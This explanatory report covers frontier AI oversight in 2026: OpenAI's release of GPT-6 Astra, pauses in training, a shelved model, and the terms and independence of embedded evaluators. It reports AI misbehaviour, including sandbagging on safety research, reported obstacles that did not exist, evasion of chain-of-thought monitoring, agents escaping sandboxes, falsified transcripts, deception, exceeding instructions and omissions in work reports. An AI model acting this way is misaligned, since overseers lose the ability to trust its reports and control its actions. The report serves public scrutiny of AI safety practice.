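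OpenAI can also change the rules. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as one of its models approached the Critical level for hacking for the first time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reason to, because the break-in had exposed dangers in training and testing that its existing safeguards had not contained. But the freedom to tighten its threshold after an incident also lets OpenAI loosen it under commercial pressure.

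### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of internal tests and expert assessments that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

By 1 September OpenAI was confident that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two V8 flaws that nobody had reported.

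Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a certain file, and another that gave an ordinary account full control of the system. These results are stronger evidence than the benchmark score because Astra could not have memorised flaws that were still unknown.

OpenAI's case for releasing the model anyway depended on its safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses filters to check requests and responses, and monitors accounts.

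### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first warning. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is too short a time to reveal harm that develops slowly. The restriction on Astra's strongest hacking abilities mattered more. Only a small group of testers could use them at first, and OpenAI planned to give more security specialists access later.

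OpenAI expected early use to show mainly where its safeguards were too strict. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review the flagged action, while a task running through the API would stop. OpenAI planned to adjust the safeguards to reduce these interruptions. This feedback is easy to collect because customers complain when their work stops, but they have no reason to complain when a safeguard lets through something it should have blocked.

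OpenAI's own staff had limited access earlier. They could not use Astra until it passed an alignment evaluation, and at first only some could use it as a programming agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company modelled its monitoring of customers' agents on the system it used for these employees.

Outside organisations tested Astra but did not decide whether to release it. The UK institute and Apollo Research evaluated its alignment, and the institute also tested how well monitors could detect misbehaviour. When OpenAI released the model, it had some of the institute's worrying findings about out-of-scope attacks.

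The system card also reported that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that the model did this mainly under instruction and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. But chain-of-thought monitoring is one of the safeguards that OpenAI strengthened after the break-in, so it was releasing a more dangerous model that its monitors could read less reliably. Six days after the launch, the company added a caution to the system card that the lack of observed failures did not prove Astra would be reliable in other settings.

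OpenAI's researchers later found a failure of this kind. While working on safety research, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most cases its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, also on thezvi, reports that in a follow-up test Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when a matched task was presented as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, quoted there, saw no evidence that this was strategic. He thought the model might find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. The model was already in general use when the public learned of the behaviour.

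### The pauses in training

A delayed release does nothing to reduce the danger while a company trains and tests a model, so OpenAI also stopped some of its internal work:

| Reason | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Break-in and Astra's hacking ability | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
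| Finding that Astra might be at the Critical level | Internal Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Piece by piece, as each project met them |
| Escape of a research model on 20 September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 1 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the great expense and delays of these pauses, and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Measures this expensive were probably not taken only for appearances.

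But the August pause did not make the training environment secure. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. After the July break-in, the company had removed many connections but kept some for logging, measurement and authentication. During the second pause, it used AI agents to attack its own systems. They found flaws in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

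OpenAI repaired these flaws and decided to train its most advanced models without internet access. It said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced that it had resumed on 23 October, about three weeks after the fact, so outsiders could not assess the repairs before training restarted.

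### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI also mentioned problems with how the model reported its work to users.

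The shelved release is the best evidence that OpenAI kept its May 2025 promise to treat deception and similar behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. Outsiders can rarely check whether it keeps that promise. No member of the public had to be harmed first, and OpenAI gave up a planned product while competing closely with Anthropic.

The decision still seems to have been OpenAI's alone. Jackson gave the company credit for it but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. His objection applies even if OpenAI was right about this model, because another company with the same test results could have decided differently. OpenAI also explained the decision to the press in general terms, without giving a score that the model had failed to reach, so outsiders could not judge from the explanations how far below the standard it was.

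### GPT-6.2 Astra and the same fault

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better at hacking than the first Astra. In a test with recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the first Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In Irregular's tests, it also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but solved none of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that the model was less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work, and reserved a less restricted version for a small, separately approved group.

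GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at its High level for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to help build better AI systems. Before expanding internal use, the company tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more strictly and built Control Room, a central system that can stop a model's tasks.

The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it was less resistant to jailbreaks in early tests. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response to the jailbreaks and was still investigating the omissions. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought.

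The omissions resemble one of the faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation in September that GPT-6.1 was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or in how it reported its work to users. The reporting fault may have been much worse in GPT-6.1, and the failure to stay within scope may have mattered more. But the comparisons OpenAI reported are with GPT-6 Astra, the last version it had released, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference between the two decisions came from a better model and how much from a more lenient standard.

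Mowshowitz thought that unchanged alignment scores were a bad sign, because a model that recognises tests more often should score better on them. He also pointed to conflicting evidence on biological risk. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model did slightly worse on OpenAI's tests for the High level and slightly better on those for the Critical level, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspected that the model had recognised some tests and underperformed. This is a guess, but the disagreement is a good reason to have more than one organisation run the tests.

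### A safeguard at release and the risk before it

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed tests before release, which shows that such tests can stop a model and that a company will sometimes accept the loss. It's less clear how often the tests miss a model they should stop. The first Astra passed them and was later found to work less effectively on safety research.

A test before release also comes too late to prevent harm from internal use. OpenAI had already paused internal deployment of another model, built for long tasks, after it caused incidents inside the company. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and reported that models that improved on the tests also behaved more safely in real use. This feedback loop worked, but it started only after real incidents. By the time OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, other models had already attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

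OpenAI has partly accepted this argument. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 release, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. The earlier stages will matter more if companies release fewer of their best models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that in late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said some unreleased models were more capable than any on the market but harder to control, and might never reach the public. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases. Anthropic said it had delayed a stage of training to improve security, and warned that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk.

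## Embedded evaluators: who chooses, pays and admits them

By autumn 2026, many of the dangers that outsiders wanted to examine were in the companies' training runs and in models they might never release. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company for an extended period with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

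An embedded evaluator can find a fault while the company can still retrain the model, and can compare the company's written procedures with what its staff do. But the evaluator depends more on the company than an outside tester does. The company decides which evaluators get in and what they can take out, and it sometimes pays them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) appeared nine days after the promises and set out what such work should involve. It recommends that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have the same access as staff who do similar work. At a minimum, they should examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned. The first agreements differ considerably from this outline and from each other.

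### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 18 September that it had chosen the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Its staff should be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about development and deployment, and speak directly to Anthropic's employees. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments.

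Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, or $200 million a year. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated that a shorter audit would cost at most $600,000, so $200 million would pay for more than 300 a year. The investment therefore probably covers much more than one team at Anthropic, and Accenture describes it as money for AI safety in general.

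The announcement leaves out most of the details needed to judge the arrangement. The five years apply to the investment, and Anthropic has not said how long the evaluators will stay, how many there will be, what they can publish, or what happens if they think a model is unsafe to release. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It promised more details once the work begins and said it would continue to train and release models in the meantime.

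The agreement is not exclusive. Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, some with their own funding. METR's team has published its report on the pace of Anthropic's AI research. Accenture does not appear to have published any findings by the start of December.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research and METR, which had both tested its models before, together with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The main terms known so far are:

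| | Task | Access | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly undermine oversight and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | No end date reported | Findings, after redactions |
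| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December | One report, after redactions, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals to monitor training runs and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | No end date reported | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

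Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining oversight, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These claims are useful because evidence could refute each of them. The results will depend heavily on which behaviour counts as undermining oversight. OpenAI's agents had already falsified parts of their own transcripts in July, though during a hacking test and not while working for employees.

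METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. It had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The two organisations have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's own announcement, sets out the clearest terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. The team can ask for more access during the six weeks, and will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

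That committee will also receive the complete report, including any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which Transluce cannot publish. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was one of these internal models. If Transluce found a similar fault in another one, the committee would learn about it but the public would not. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would also examine how test results affect release decisions.

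Apollo has different restrictions. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found a gap in the logs. Otherwise it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limited its conclusions.

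None of the evaluators at either company is known to have the power to delay a release. Transluce comes closest, because it can take its concerns to the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. None of the four appears to have published findings from the new agreements by the start of December, when Transluce was due to start work.

### How the access compares with the promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable, and other researchers quickly made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the staff messaging service.

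Even Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

In the Hugging Face break-in, three groups of OpenAI staff had each seen part of the problem, and one let a suspicious run continue. An assessor with access to model checkpoints and transcripts could have found the agents' message board. But to learn why nobody stopped the tests, the assessor would have needed to read what the groups wrote to each other or talk to people whom OpenAI might not have thought to approve.

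Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The objection to different terms is weaker, since studying a model's internals requires different access from reviewing test questions.

A more serious gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare audits of models, the systems around them, and company governance. They expect results about models to go out of date fastest and cost the most to obtain. Results about governance stay valid longest, because committees and lines of authority change less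 often than models do. OpenAI's first phase mostly covers subjects on which conclusions will soon be out of date.

Companies also worry about leaks, and OpenAI took strict precautions during its summer review with METR and Redwood Research. According to CNA, each organisation sent one researcher, OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

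By that standard, the November agreements are an improvement, because they let both Transluce and Apollo Research tell readers when a redaction affects their conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Shortly before it announced the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the official reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Two of them link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI denies.

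Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the dismissed employees shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company has to be able to act against real leaks, and former employees in a dispute with it are not neutral witnesses. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, whatever the reason for them. Employees who are unsure whether something is confidential now have more reason to keep it from an assessor, and embedded evaluation depends on employees volunteering information that a document request would miss.

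All three regard the November announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to abandon it quietly.

### Small evaluators and large clients

The organisations that examine frontier AI are tiny compared with the companies they examine. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Beth Barnes had founded it two years earlier, after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop AI safety tests. Accenture is the exception, with about 799,000 people and annual revenue of about $70 billion.

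METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it has disclosed that its free use of developers' models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

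Transluce also takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for computing, devices and workspace. Press accounts of the agreements with Apollo and Goodfire mention no fee. Goodfire's position is unusual because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down. thezvi welcomes Goodfire's work but thinks it looks much like ordinary contract work for OpenAI, whose researchers are its main audience.

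An evaluator that refuses payment still has little bargaining power. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio disclosed this and reduced the scope of its tests. Its only other choice was to refuse, which would have left the public with less information about the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

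### The open letter and Accenture's other business

On the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

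- No frontier AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

The letter does not object to payment itself, so Anthropic's fee is compatible with it unless the fee depends on the results. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is much harder to reconcile with the letter. In December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership and a joint business group. According to TechInformed, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic also described a joint product to help companies adopt that tool.

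Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients use the models that Faculty now evaluates. If Faculty reported that a new Claude model was unsafe, it would damage a product that colleagues elsewhere in Accenture were selling. This could matter even if nobody at Accenture told Faculty what to write, because the evaluators would know about the partnership and their managers would know what losing a client costs.

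Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment on the conflict, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that do not address it. In its announcement, Anthropic argued more generally that embedded evaluators leave it responsible for safety and make that responsibility easier to verify. That argument depends on readers trusting the evaluators. The companies could have described a separation between Faculty and the sales business, or a rule about who reviews Faculty's findings. Accounting firms use such arrangements, though these do not end the shared ownership.

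### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how such conflicts affect auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report the results to the state's pollution board. Factories traditionally chose and paid these auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the board over two years, 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new arrangement, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new arrangement:

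- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of money from the factory.
- An independent technical team measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again, at random, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks.

Because factories were assigned to the two groups at random, the groups were alike on average, and later differences between them were probably due to the new arrangement. The researchers also measured pollution independently in both groups, since they could not tell from an auditor's report whether the auditor was lying.

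Under the old arrangement, audit reports were largely useless. Far more readings fell just below the legal limit than the true emissions would have produced. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but according to independent measurements, 59% did. So out of every 100 factories, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those, more than half, should have failed.

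Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the factory did not choose or pay them. A lack of skill or equipment is therefore unlikely to explain the errors in the old reports.

Factories under the new arrangement also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters. These reductions mattered more than the truthful reports, because such reports are only useful if they lead to less pollution.

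Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each change contributed. The changes probably reinforced each other. Random assignment and central payment removed an auditor's reason to please the factory, and re-checks gave the auditor a reason to work carefully. If a re-check covers 20% of readings, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the re-check will include at least one.

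### What carries over to AI

AI companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back, as Gujarat's factories could under the old arrangement. Anthropic also pays Accenture. OpenAI does not pay METR or Transluce, but it gives them access they cannot get elsewhere, and losing that access could hurt an evaluator as much as losing a fee.

There is no sign that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and METR has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. The pressure seems to affect what evaluators examine and how they describe it more than the results they report. METR dropped some unflattering claims from its assessment of four companies, and after the break-in the investigators softened the emphasis and tone of some passages. Re-measuring a few results would not reveal what evaluators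 had failed to examine.

A central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Six companies signed the White House accord described below. If each paid $10 million a year into it, the pool would have $60 million, enough for up to 60 long audits, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $1 million or more each. Anthropic already supports pooled funding in principle. An independent body would have to run the pool, because companies that governed it together could still favour lenient evaluators.

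Random assignment is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could measure a chimney's emissions. Few organisations can investigate whether a model is scheming, and each has its own methods. Drawing lots could send an expert in model internals to review a company's incident procedures. A public body could instead choose a qualified evaluator for each task, which would still take the choice away from the company. Companies would need to be able to object to an individual on security grounds, but they could be required to give that body their reasons.

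Re-checks would work for some questions. A second team could rerun a sample of jailbreaks, recount how many internal actions a monitor covered, or compare a release decision with the company's written rules. The company would have to preserve the exact version of the model that the first team tested. It is much less clear how to re-check a judgement that a model has no hidden goal. There is no agreed measurement to repeat, so two careful, honest teams could disagree.

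Gujarat also had a legal limit on emissions and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding it. Factories had to be audited and knew that a truthful report could cost them money. An AI company, however, can usually end an evaluation or ignore its findings without breaking the law. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Copying only Gujarat's payment system might therefore produce more honest reports without making any model safer.

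### Legal routes to an outside audit

At the end of September 2026, no law required outside evaluation of frontier models, according to NPR. The existing commitments and some proposals differ mainly in who appoints the auditor:

| Route | Who appoints the auditor | What must be shown | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | That an independent auditor or evaluator has assessed its safety practices | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary |
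| EU Code of Practice, commitment 8 | The company assigns responsibility and may keep the work in-house | Whether its processes for managing systemic risk are adequate | Duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary |
| California's SB 813, early 2025 version | The developer, from private bodies that the attorney general has approved | That the model meets the chosen body's standards | Voluntary certification |
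| California's AB 1405, 2025 version | Left to other laws | That the auditor has registered with the state | January 2027 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This may well be true, because the accord commits its signatories to much less than Altman promised. A company can comply with it while choosing the evaluator, the subject of the evaluation and most of the conditions.

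Gomez and colleagues explain that under commitment 8, a company that signs the European Code must assign responsibility for assessing its own risk management, and the results must go to its board or an equivalent body. An internal audit department can do this work. Its staff could have better access than any embedded evaluator and would not need a new contract for every question. But they are employees of the company they assess, and the public may never see their reports.

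As an incentive, the early version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a body that was too close to the industry. But developers would have chosen which approved body to use, so a lenient one could have attracted more customers. This is similar to Gujarat's old arrangement, in which auditors also needed official approval but still reported what their clients wanted.

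The 2025 version of AB 1405 required auditors to register with a state agency before doing audits mandated by state law, and it let the public report misconduct to that agency. A register would make it easier to trace a bad auditor from one client to the next, but it would not change who chooses and pays the auditor.
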